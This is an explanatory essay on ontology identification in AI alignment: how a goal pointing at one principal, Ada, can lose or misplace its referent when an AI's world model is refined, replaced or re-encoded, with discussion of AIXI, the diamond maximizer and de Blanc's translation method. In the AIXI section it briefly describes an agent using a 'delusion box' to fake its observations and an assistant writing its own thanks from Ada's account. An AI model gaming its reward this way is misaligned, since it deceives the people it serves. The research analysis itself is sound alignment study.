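# Ontology identification for the human an AI is meant to serve

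## What does it mean for an AI's goal to refer to a person?

Ontology identification is the problem of tying an AI's goal to the intended things in the world, whatever model of the world the AI comes to use. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended aims. The intended thing can be a substance, a state of affairs or human values in general, but here it is one person, the *principal*, whose wishes the AI should serve. Some proposals for safe AI give the system a goal such as "do what Ada wants". Designers state that goal in the terms of the model the AI has when they build it. A capable AI will keep revising its model, and the goal may no longer refer to Ada afterwards.

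### World models, goals and pointers

An AI's *world model* is its internal account of what exists and how things behave, which it uses to predict the results of actions. People use the term loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it broadly as a learned representation of some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model leaves most things out. A weather model, for example, includes air pressure but not people. A model's *ontology* is the basic kinds of things and properties it contains. A household robot's ontology might include rooms, cups and people.

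Not every AI has a separate component that its builders could label as the world model, because engineers train many systems only to choose good actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this makes less difference than one might expect. They considered an agent that can pursue sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, with a chance of success that is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. From the agent's choices alone, they showed how to recover the probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another given state. The method is to set the agent either-or goals. The branch it goes for reveals which one it can more probably complete, and enough of these choices fix $P$ to within

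$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an even chance ($P = 0.5$) and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 11 percentage points when $n = 51$ and about 3 when $n = 501$. The proof assumes an agent that sees the full state of its environment and never randomizes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops both assumptions, but the model recovered from a randomizing agent is less accurate.

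So it is fair to assume that a capable assistant has a world model in some form. But the theorem takes the list of states as given. It proves that the agent contains the information, but not what categories the agent stores it in, so anyone who wants to find "Ada" still has to work out how the agent represents her.

Formally, a *goal* is a *utility function*, a rule $U$ that assigns a number to every state the model can describe, with higher numbers for better states. The AI takes the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$, where $s$ runs over the model's states. Today's assistants get their aims through training and have no such function written down, but the formalism is still useful because using it requires specifying what the goal is a function *of*. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) identifies a problem with this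 dependence. $U$ has values only for the states of one particular ontology, so an AI given a different set of states cannot score any of them until something translates $U$. The paper proposes a way to do this translation automatically.

For the goal "do what Ada wants", $U$ has to find Ada in a given state. Whatever finds her is the *pointer*. The AI's raw inputs are pixels, sounds and keystrokes, and it infers Ada's presence from them. This makes her a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model infers to explain observations but does not observe directly. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that most of what humans care about is also latent. For example, people want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. A latent variable seems like a real object to whoever holds the model, but it may not correspond to one. The pointer in the AI's goal therefore refers to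 the real Ada only through a variable in the AI's model, and it can fail if the goal stops picking out that variable or if the variable stops matching her.

### Why refer to a person at all

Giving an AI a goal that refers to a person avoids having to specify human values, which nobody knows how to write down completely. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives this difficulty as one reason to build AI with a single overriding objective, to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control it. ("Corrigible" means easy to correct.) A principal can also notice and point out mistakes that would remain in a list of values. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) also refers to a person when it defines alignment as "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", where A is the AI and H its human operator. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples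 for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, as long as it was trying to get what that person wanted. The AI can learn what H wants, but H's identity can't be left open in the same way, since everything the AI learns about wants has to be about the right person. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025) judges that following instructions is already the main target developers aim at in practice, though Herd has become less confident that it is easy to hit. Whether a person is an easier target than human values is also disputed.

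### Ada and her four features

Suppose an assistant runs Ada's household and correspondence. It recognises her by four features: her face, her voice, her account login, and a living body that its sensors register in the room. Suppose too that these features have always appeared together in the assistant's observations. Its first model therefore has a single element for Ada, with the four features as evidence for it, and the designers define the goal in terms of that element. A state scores high if what Ada wants is happening in it.

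Four features that can each be present or absent allow 16 combinations, and the assistant has encountered two of them. For the other 14, neither its data nor its goal settles whether Ada is there. A face and a voice without a body could be a recording, and a login with nothing else could be a colleague who has her password. The designers may not have been careless, since nothing they saw would have raised the question. The assistant's competence is not a safeguard either. The bound that Richens and colleagues derived is weak, in relative terms, for rare events, so an assistant could serve Ada very well for years and still have no accurate idea of how often her login and her body appear without each other.

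### How the world model can change

A *refinement* keeps the old distinctions and adds new ones. For example, the assistant learns biology, and its model now represents Ada as trillions of cells. Each detailed state of the new model falls under one state of the old model. If $f$ is the function that removes the extra detail, the assistant can score a new state $s'$ as $U(f(s'))$, and the old goal carries over. But someone or something has to choose $f$. If Ada's cells are alive but her brain has permanently stopped, the new model describes her body precisely, but nothing in the old model determines whether that state belongs under "Ada is here" or "Ada is gone".

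After a *replacement*, the old basic categories no longer appear as basic elements. For example, the assistant might adopt a model that contains only fields, meaning quantities with a value at every point in space and time, and no objects, bodies or people. This model may predict Ada's next email better than the old one did, but it has no element for Ada, so $U$ lacks the input it needs. Ada still corresponds to some very complicated pattern in the field values, but the goal does not specify which pattern, or where it ends. De Blanc gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its classical physics defines through the motion of atoms. The agent then moves to a quantum model that may not mention atoms.

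A model can also change without any discovery about the world, through *re-encoding*, in which the AI finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. Many learned world models compress the AI's observations into a list of numbers $z$, and training determines what each number stands for. Suppose $U$ reads Ada's situation from certain entries in that list. Further training then finds a more efficient code, $z' = Rz$, where $R$ is an invertible matrix that mixes the entries (real re-encodings are more complicated), and adjusts the rest of the model to match. The model's predictions don't change, but $U$, applied to $z'$, now reads a blend of numbers that used to stand for other things. The correct goal would be $U(R^{-1}z')$, and writing it requires knowing $R$, which nobody recorded.

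Re-encoding is the least exotic of these changes and probably the first to arrive. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem of specifying an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. A companion article, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, argues that a computational discovery that changes the best way to represent diamonds should come much earlier than a physical discovery that changes what diamonds are made of. An AI with limited computing power cannot track individual atoms, so it needs a model with several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It has reason to revise that model whenever doing so saves computation.

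Yudkowsky bases this forecast on how any reasoner with limited resources has to work, and he offers no measurements for it. It fits how developers build AI now, because each further round of training can shift a system's internal code, while a new theory of fundamental physics appears perhaps once or twice a century. For Ada, the trouble could begin with an ordinary software update that leaves the assistant's predictions looking the same as before.

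### How the pointer can fail

The pointer may refer to nothing. Wentworth imagines a person who wants ghosts to be happy in fact, not only in the person's own beliefs. An AI that tries to help this person has no ghosts to make happy. Ada's case is more hopeful because she exists and only the model's entry for her has disappeared, but the effect on the AI's behaviour can be just as bad. If no state contains an Ada for $U$ to evaluate, $U$ may return the same number for every state. Every action then has the same expected utility, so the goal gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another.

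The pointer may also fit several candidates. Suppose Ada is unconscious in hospital while a program she set up keeps answering her messages and calls from her account, in a synthetic copy of her voice. The assistant used to recognise her by her face, living body, voice and login. The patient matches the first two and the program matches the others, and nothing in the goal determines which one it refers to. An assistant that gave the two equal weight would trade off the patient's wishes against the program's outputs.

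Finally, the pointer may refer to one definite thing other than Ada. If the login is the easiest feature to track, a re-encoding might leave $U$ reading from the login alone, and the assistant would then serve whoever holds the account. Tests under ordinary conditions would reveal no difference while Ada holds it, but if someone stole her password, the assistant would serve the thief. Wentworth describes another case, in which an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to worlds where the pictures happen to include mass graves, but they miss killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that people mainly want mass killings to stay out of the news. Its pointer refers to what the raters noticed instead of what they cared about, which was whether anyone was being killed.

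These failures differ in how easily engineers could catch them. Engineers can easily log a search for Ada that returns nothing. A tie between candidates will show up if the assistant compares them before it acts. A pointer to the wrong thing is the most dangerous failure because it returns a single answer with high confidence, just as a correct pointer does.

### Losing Ada and not caring about her

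An AI might also know exactly who Ada is and not care what she wants, which is a different fault. Christiano treats alignment as a matter of an assistant's motives, separate from its knowledge and ability. An assistant who knew everything about H would make fewer mistakes about H but would not be more aligned.

An AI's goal can stop referring to Ada even if the AI is not ignorant of her. An AI with a better world model will almost certainly know more about her, in whatever terms it now uses, because it needs that knowledge to predict what she does. But it can lose the connection between that knowledge and its goal.

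The two faults can look identical from outside, because in both the assistant ignores Ada's requests, but they need different repairs. Developers who suspect indifference might train the assistant to give more weight to what "Ada" wants. If "Ada" has come to mean whoever holds the account, that training makes the assistant give more weight to what the thief wants. Christiano suggests that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with H at all. He raises this as a difficulty with AI of very low capability, but an AI of very high capability could be in the same position after a change of ontology.

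## Why is a goal about diamonds hard to define, and does the difficulty extend to persons?

A goal about Ada is hard to state partly because people disagree about what a person is. Yudkowsky chose diamond to avoid that kind of disagreement. In the diamond-maximizer problem, the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. If such a simple goal is still hard to specify, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle.

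The problem also allows the AI unlimited computing power, so letting it think for longer wouldn't help it find the diamonds. The easiest version of the problem puts the AI on a computer that the outside world can affect only through its inputs, with no similar agents around. Yudkowsky thinks ontology identification is probably the main difficulty left in that version.

Some researchers doubt that this is a useful test. Paul Christiano commented under Yudkowsky's article that it may not be much easier than the real problem. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, called it a "seriously mistaken subproblem choice" in a reply to *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. Turner thinks that an AI devoted to a single quantity is probably extremely hard to get, and that assuming unlimited computing power makes people think too much about exhaustive search. The complaint about maximizing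 is fair, since nobody needs an assistant that maximizes Ada's satisfaction. But even an AI that only mildly favours diamonds, or Ada, has to represent them somehow, which is the relevant problem here.

### AIXI: the model may contain diamonds, but no rule finds them

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. Each of its hypotheses is a computer program that predicts observations and rewards from the agent's actions. Hutter's introduction, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, assumes only that some computable probability distribution generates the environment. A program of $n$ bits starts with weight $2^{-n}$, so ten extra bits make its starting weight about a thousand times smaller. AIXI discards the programs that predict wrongly and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the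 upper bound on one measure of intelligence, average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight.

Suppose AIXI should maximize diamond instead of reward. Its best programs presumably represent the environment somehow, but Arbital points out that there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in an arbitrary program's representation. Only the program's output has a known meaning, because it has to match the webcam data. In the article's extreme example, a program predicts that data by simulating another universe, in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and has a motive to predict AIXI's inputs. To count diamonds, a utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilization and read its thoughts, and even this would work only if the civilization had already worked out how much diamond there is around AIXI.

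AIXI avoids ontological crises because its goal refers only to its inputs, and, as De Blanc notes, the set of possible input sequences stays the same however the agent's theories change. But an AI whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds can put pictures in front of its webcam. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) reviews an argument by Ring and Orseau about an agent that might have a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its own observations. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $r < 1$ the average reward it can get without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$. With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, using the box is worth at least 0.95 and not using it at most 0.81, so the agent uses the box. Hibbard adds that these arguments are not complete proofs.

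*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of other utility functions, partly because alignment may call for goals that users can specify. These functions still assign values to histories of actions and inputs, which don't list diamonds. Someone could define a history's utility as the expected amount of diamond in a world that produced it, but calculating this requires the missing rule for determining how much diamond a world contains.

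This step is just as hard for Ada, since nothing in a program that predicts her emails marks which part of it is Ada. The shortcut of defining the goal by inputs is also more tempting in her case than with diamonds, because much of what an assistant needs from her arrives as text. But an assistant whose goal is to receive thanks from Ada's account could write the thanks itself.

### AIXI-atomic: a readable model that is false

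In an Arbital thought experiment, a designer in 1900 who knows about atoms but not nuclei builds a variant of AIXI called AIXI-atomic. Its hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, written in one fixed format. Each carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Diamond is then easy to find by counting the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. A fixed rule converts simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into predicted data. The agent uses the real webcam's data to update the probabilities of its hypotheses, then chooses the action with the most expected diamond.

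*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that agents of this kind typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. This is a weak assumption for AIXI, which considers so many hypotheses, but it is false for AIXI-atomic. When AIXI-atomic sees results from quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation it can express is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. What it would do is unclear, but there is no reason to expect it to produce real diamonds.

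It might seem that the designer could fix this by letting the agent believe in quantum universes too. But if the diamond counter stays as it was, it finds no type-6 objects there and returns the same number $c$ for every quantum universe. Let $A$ be the set of atomic universes and $Q$ the set of quantum ones. The expected utility of a plan $\pi$ is

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{w \in A} P(w)\,U(w,\pi) \;+\; c\,P(Q)$$

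The agent's plans can't change which kind of universe it lives in, so the last term is the same for every plan and doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum universe. If the universe is atomic, one plan would yield two tonnes of diamond and another would yield one. The agent picks the first plan because its expected yield is a millionth of a tonne higher. An agent that gave quantum universes zero probability would rank all plans in the same order, so ignoring a kind of universe produces the same behaviour as refusing to believe in it. Further evidence for quantum mechanics never changes the ranking.

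Similarly, suppose the first model used by Ada's assistant treats each person as one indivisible element with wishes as a property, and the assistant's goal is defined in terms of that property. The assistant then learns that brains consist of cells and that a head injury can change what someone wants. If nobody rebinds the goal to the new model, the assistant acts for the sake of remote possibilities in which an indivisible Ada exists and all the evidence about cells is misleading. In some of them, her messages would still be a good guide to her wishes, so the assistant might keep doing what she asks. In others, the woman at the keyboard would be a puppet, and her messages might not reflect Ada's wishes. The assistant's behaviour would depend on which of these possibilities it found most likely, which no designer would have considered.

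### Rebinding, and the carbon-14 question

A sensible agent that wanted diamonds and learned nuclear physics would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would count those. The *utility rebinding* problem is how to get an AI to do this, by redefining the terms of its goal so that they refer to the intended things in its new model. Arbital says that nobody has a formula for this, or even a candidate.

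Rebinding also involves choices that did not arise in the old model. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight, which makes the atom heavier without changing the bonds it forms. The 1900 model had no neutrons, so the old goal doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written that clause. For diamond, the choice hardly matters. Yudkowsky is happy with any crisp definition, as long as maximizing it produces something people would recognize as diamond.

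Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from such edge cases, for instance by asking how an agent would rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods.

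This separation is useful in Ada's case. On an ordinary morning, when she is healthy, awake and alone in the kitchen, any reasonable rule for finding her among cells will pick out the same ones. Whether her gut bacteria are part of her makes no difference to what she wants for breakfast. But if she has lost consciousness and software is answering her messages, reasonable rules will give different answers, and better physics won't settle which is right.

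### Do the missing formalisms exist now?

The Arbital article suggests two approaches. The first is a multi-level map, a model that describes the same things at several levels of detail. A goal defined at an upper level, where diamond is a hard, clear material, might still apply after the underlying physics is revised. But according to the article, no probability theory for such maps was known, even one that assumed unlimited computing power. Such a theory would have to leave the lower level partly blank, handle uncertainty, and let the agent learn its own maps from evidence instead of relying on one that a designer made by hand.

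The other suggestion is to restrict the language in which the AI states its hypotheses. AIXI's language can express the truth but is unreadable, while AIXI-atomic's is easy to read but too limited to express the truth. The article calls for a language that is both readable and able to express the truth, built from objects, causes and categories. As a simplified example, it offers dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as a set of variables and show how each depends on others over time. The hope is that the simplest successful hypothesis in such a language, if it were rich enough, would already contain diamond, perhaps as category number 803,844, and that designers could find it by looking for the right structure, such as a unit bonded to four similar units in a tetrahedron. The risk is that a language able to express everything can also express a simulation of some unreadable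 program, which would bring back the original difficulty.

The statement that there were no candidate formulas was too strong even when Arbital published it. De Blanc had already proposed an automatic translation, and Hibbard had proposed computing utility from a learned model. Hibbard's agent first finds the most probable model $q$ given its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores that history by

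$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h,z)$$

where $z$ runs over the possible histories of the model's internal states. The score therefore depends on things the model infers and not just on what the agent sees. Designers have to write the goal before the model exists, so they supply specifications for the agent to match against whatever structures it later learns. Hibbard even mentions specific humans as possible targets, specified by name and address, a physical description, images and other recordings.

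That is very close to a goal about Ada. But Hibbard demonstrates the method on only two simple examples and gives no general rule for matching, which is the hard part of rebinding. Hibbard also accepts that a specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

There has been more progress on readable models. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent infers from its observations what objects exist and their types, properties and relations. It describes this ontology in plain language, estimates its uncertainty about the objects, and writes the game's mechanics as Python code. An engineer would know where to look for a particular type of object. This is a good part of what Arbital asked for, though in worlds far simpler than a household. But the three formats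 describe the same objects in different ways, whereas a multi-level map would have to connect Ada to her organs and cells, and keep that connection while the model of cells changes.

These works offer candidate formulas and working examples, but none contains a general method for rebinding or a theory of multi-level maps that meets Arbital's requirements. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which discusses how long training should keep reshaping what an AI wants, still lists ontological crises among the main challenges if that reshaping stops early.

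A commenter on the Arbital article thinks the whole problem comes from the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into a model, which everyone agrees is hopeless for realistic goals. An AI that learned a concept from its observations could presumably relearn it under a new theory of physics. The objection weakens AIXI-atomic as a forecast, since nobody plans to build anything like it, but it leaves open whether the relearned concept would be the same one and whether the AI's goal would then refer to it.

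### Chimpanzees and the parts of a person

For persons, the counterpart of the carbon-14 question is a moral one. Arbital's example is whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something people should care about a great deal. As long as "person" refers to whole human minds, everything familiar falls clearly inside or outside the category. The difficulty arises with the discovery that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will include or exclude chimpanzees, so whoever writes it takes a position on how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps without noticing.

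The same choice can decide whether Ada still counts as a person. Suppose her assistant rebinds "person" to brains that can use recursive language, which excludes chimpanzees. Ada then has a stroke and loses her language, although she still recognizes her family and makes it clear that she wants to go home. By the new definition she is no longer a person, so the assistant has no principal. Given the same medical facts, a definition that required only empathy and means-end reasoning would still include her, but it would also include chimpanzees.

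Technical skill alone can't make this choice, and it is not clear what data could. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the puzzle of where an AI would get information about human values if it needed to understand them to identify human concepts, but had trained only on a limited set of answers to purely factual questions. Ada's assistant could train on thousands of correct answers about whether she is in the room and still have no information about what to do after a stroke, unless someone had included that case.

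### How people coped with atoms

Humans learned that people consist of atoms, and nearly all went on caring about their families. Some feel anguish at the idea, dating back to Democritus, that only atoms and the void really exist. Arbital treats this as a human version of the ontology identification problem. People's desires respond to a built-in way of representing other people, and picturing atoms doesn't trigger those desires.

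Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that when something people value turns out to consist of certain parts, they should by default value the parts, in that arrangement, as they valued the whole. The article imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. A confused member of this species could stop valuing warmth or start valuing that motion. Both positions are consistent, and someone who fully held either one would not want to switch. Consistency alone therefore doesn't give an AI a reason to go on caring about Ada. The article argues for the rescue by appealing to feelings that its human readers already have, and an AI whose goal returns a constant may have nothing comparable.

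Heat is also an easy case, because it corresponds closely to one physical quantity. According to the article, the case would be harder if the species had also counted the "heat" of chili peppers as warmth. *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it is moderately obvious what humans would want. Discovering that Ada consists of atoms is such an example, but discovering two equally good copies of her would not be.

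Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) gives a different account, in which people who learned about atoms kept a model where the self, other people and inert matter are basic. They kept their values as they were and added rules for consulting physics when it is useful, without rebinding anything. Dai contrasts this with a robot that collects loose change. When a prankster replaces its everyday model with particle physics, its utility function no longer receives the list of objects it takes as input, and the robot crashes. Even losing faith in God is a mild change compared with the robot's, because other people stay in the believer's model.

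Dai's account seems closer to the truth. Nobody can say which arrangements of particles amount to Ada, yet her friends recognize her easily. If they had translated their affection for her into physical terms, someone ought to be able to write down at least part of the translation. One commenter on the post replies that no translation is necessary, because the world determines what people see and what they see determines what they value, which already makes their values a function of the physical world. That is true, but the function includes their mistakes, so it would assign a good enough recording of Ada the same value as Ada herself.

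The human case is good evidence that caring about a person can survive a new theory of what people are made of. An AI might lose its old model of persons in an update, though, and the human case is only weak evidence that it could then connect its goal to the new one, because people never gave up their old model. Designers could try to copy the human arrangement by keeping a permanent model of persons and letting more detailed models inform it. Dai expects the human approach to fail if people come to have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds without clear boundaries.

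### Where Ada is harder than diamond, and where she is easier

Any piece of diamond satisfies a goal about diamonds, so an AI that finds two possible diamonds can count both. Ada is one individual, and two candidates for Ada may want incompatible things. She is also harder to describe. Diamond can be identified anywhere in the universe by its four bonds in a tetrahedron, but a description of human anatomy fits billions of people. Ada differs from them in particulars such as her face and her memories, most of which change over her lifetime. The AI also has to find her wishes in the new model, whereas with diamond it only has to find the material. And designers can decide however they like whether carbon-14 counts as diamond, but a careless definition of Ada could wrong her.

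Ada is easier to identify than diamond because the task is smaller. A diamond maximizer applies its definition to all the matter it can reach, so it would exploit any flaw on an enormous scale. Ada's assistant has to identify one woman, on one planet, for a few decades. Theories of fundamental physics may hardly change in that time, although re-encodings will still happen. The assistant also has reason to keep some concept of Ada at an upper level of its model, because it could hardly predict events in her home without one. A diamond maximizer may have no such reason to keep the old concept of diamond once it has a better theory of matter. Ada can also complain about mistakes, which a diamond can't, but that helps only if the assistant still recognizes the complaint as hers.

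## Can a goal be translated automatically from an old world model to a new one?

De Blanc proposed an automatic way to carry a goal over from an old world model to a new one. The method compares the two models to work out which new states correspond to which old ones, then scores each new state accordingly. In the paper's one small example, it works well for a goal that the agent's sensors single out. Other goals can become compromises that nobody chose, and a goal about one person could become attached to someone else.

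### How the method works

De Blanc's models are simple machines with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the machine moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. Both the move and the reading can be random. A model consists entirely of a matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$, which gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

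The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ have different lists of states. The possible actions and sensor readings are the same in both, because the paper treats them as fixed features of the agent's body. The translation $\phi$ takes a state $s'$ of the new model and returns a probability for each state $s$ of the old one. The new score of $s'$ is then an average of old scores:

$$(U\circ\phi)(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\,U(s)$$

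If every probability is 0 or 1, $\phi$ is just a function that removes extra detail, like the $f$ that translates a goal when the world model is refined.

De Blanc sets three requirements for $\phi$. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Second, if the models are identical apart from the names, $\phi$ should match each state with its counterpart. Third, if they are nearly identical, $\phi$ should come close to such a matching. De Blanc justifies the third requirement by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

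To find $\phi$, the method also looks for a map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, we can translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the models swapped, and corresponding states should produce similar sensor readings.

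"Close" here means a small *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly one probability distribution $Q$ approximates another, $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log_2\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the two are the same. If $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.74 bits, and with the coins swapped it is 0.53. If $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows, the divergence is infinite. For matrices, the method adds up the divergences of the columns, and it chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to minimize

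$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix dimensions clash, but its verbal description is clear.)

In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why the paper uses this measure, which isn't symmetric. The asymmetry does little harm, because the paper treats each model's own matrices as the true distribution $P$. The infinite penalty matters more, and it affects the paper's own example.

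### From four positions to five

An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The best of ten runs gave these probabilities for $\phi$:

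| New position | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | The new middle position is split about equally between the old second and third, and the other four each have one counterpart. Averaging the old scores with these probabilities gives $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor. That is what most people would expect it to do.

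The paper translates only one goal, but the same probabilities can be used to translate any other. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third position, $U = (0, 0, 1, 0)$. The translated goal is $(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)$, which gives the new fourth position a value of 1 and the middle about half that. In the old corridor, the third position was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor these are different positions, and the original goal doesn't determine which of them mattered. The translation gives the higher value to the position one step from the right end, so if the designers had installed a charger two steps from the left end, the agent would walk past it.

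The half marks also affect the agent's choices. It would rather be certain of standing in the middle than take a 49% chance of the fourth position and a 51% chance of the left end, though nobody decided that it should have this preference. Goals that are a matter of degree translate better. If the old positions score 0, 1, 2 and 3 because further right is better, the new ones score about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

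The translation preserves the ends because the sensors distinguish them from the other positions. The sensor term $D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi)$ is zero whenever $\phi$ maps each end to the corresponding old end and the three inner positions to any mixture of the old inner ones, so this term fixes only the ends.

How the inner positions match depends on what happens when the agent moves. A step right from the new fourth position leads to the right end, as it did from the old third position, so those two match. The new middle position, unlike any old position, is not next to either end. Suppose $\phi$ identified it with the old second position. The old model would then predict that a step left leads to the left end, but it leads to the new second position. If the ends are matched exactly, this translation gives zero probability to something the new model is certain of, and the divergence is infinite.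 Identifying the middle with the old third position fails in the same way on the other side, so the search has to split the middle between the two. A measure without infinite penalties might have picked one side, which would have given the agent a different goal. Part of the agent's goal therefore depends on the choice of divergence measure, which has nothing to do with what its designers wanted.

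De Blanc observes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the old positions, since the ends return to themselves and the inner ones do so about 85% of the time, but the new middle position returns to itself only 28% of the time.

The commenters also worried that choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms is premature. The corridor example partly supports this. The search found the right end without any philosophy, but no amount of searching could discover what "third position" was for. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. A model built from 30 yes-or-no facts already has about a billion states, and $\phi$ would need a column for each. The search also found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves. Each is a different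 translation, so an agent that stopped at a poor one would have a different goal and could pursue it just as confidently.

### Ada and her twin

De Blanc gives no example with people, so applying the method to Ada is an extrapolation from the formula. If the assistant's camera and microphone reliably distinguish Ada from everyone else, she is like the end of the corridor. The sensor terms will match new states that produce her face and voice with old states that did, whether the new model consists of bodies, cells or fields. This requires no theory of what a person is, but it does require the same camera and microphone, and the paper lists replaced sensors among the problems it leaves open.

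Now suppose Ada lives with her identical twin, Bea. They look and sound alike and share an account, and the assistant's first model has an element for each of them, with the same effects on everything it predicts. The designers wrote the goal in terms of Ada's element. Swapping the two names would change no number in the model. So for every $\phi$ there is another that fits exactly as well with the sisters exchanged, and under that one the assistant serves Bea. The names would distinguish the two translations, but the first requirement is that the method ignore names. A new model that can tell the twins apart, perhaps by how they walk, doesn't help, because the old model contains nothing to compare their walks with.

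Exact ties like this will be rare, and an assistant with such a model could not reliably have told which sister it was serving before the change either. Near-ties are more worrying. Suppose Ada and her husband both give the assistant instructions, and its model distinguishes them only by a few details. The method adds up errors over all states and does not use $U$, so it gives no extra weight to the states that decide whom the assistant serves. A map that confused the couple could have a lower total error than the correct map because it matched the heating system slightly better. Designers could reduce this risk by giving more weight to the states that matter to the goal, or by fixing some matches by hand. But they would then need to know which new states contain Ada, and the method was meant to provide that information.

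### Can the agent just keep its first ontology?

A commenter in another early forum discussion of ontological crises objected that the kind of AI people had in mind could never have one. If designers state the AI's goal and its initial hypotheses in the same ontology, learning only moves probability between those hypotheses. If the evidence doesn't fit, the AI either becomes increasingly confused or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, models the strange evidence using its original categories. The utility function still applies in both cases, so no translation is needed.

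The objection is correct about that kind of agent, but it is not very reassuring. The commenter acknowledged that the goal may no longer correspond to reality the way the designers intended, which is what happens to AIXI-atomic.

De Blanc's own plan for practical use also avoids a crisis while the agent is running. The programmer would write the goal for one understandable ontology, and the method would translate it into a family of others before anyone switched the agent on, so the agent would have a complete utility function from the start. This still relies on $\phi$ being right and on the family containing a model close to the truth.

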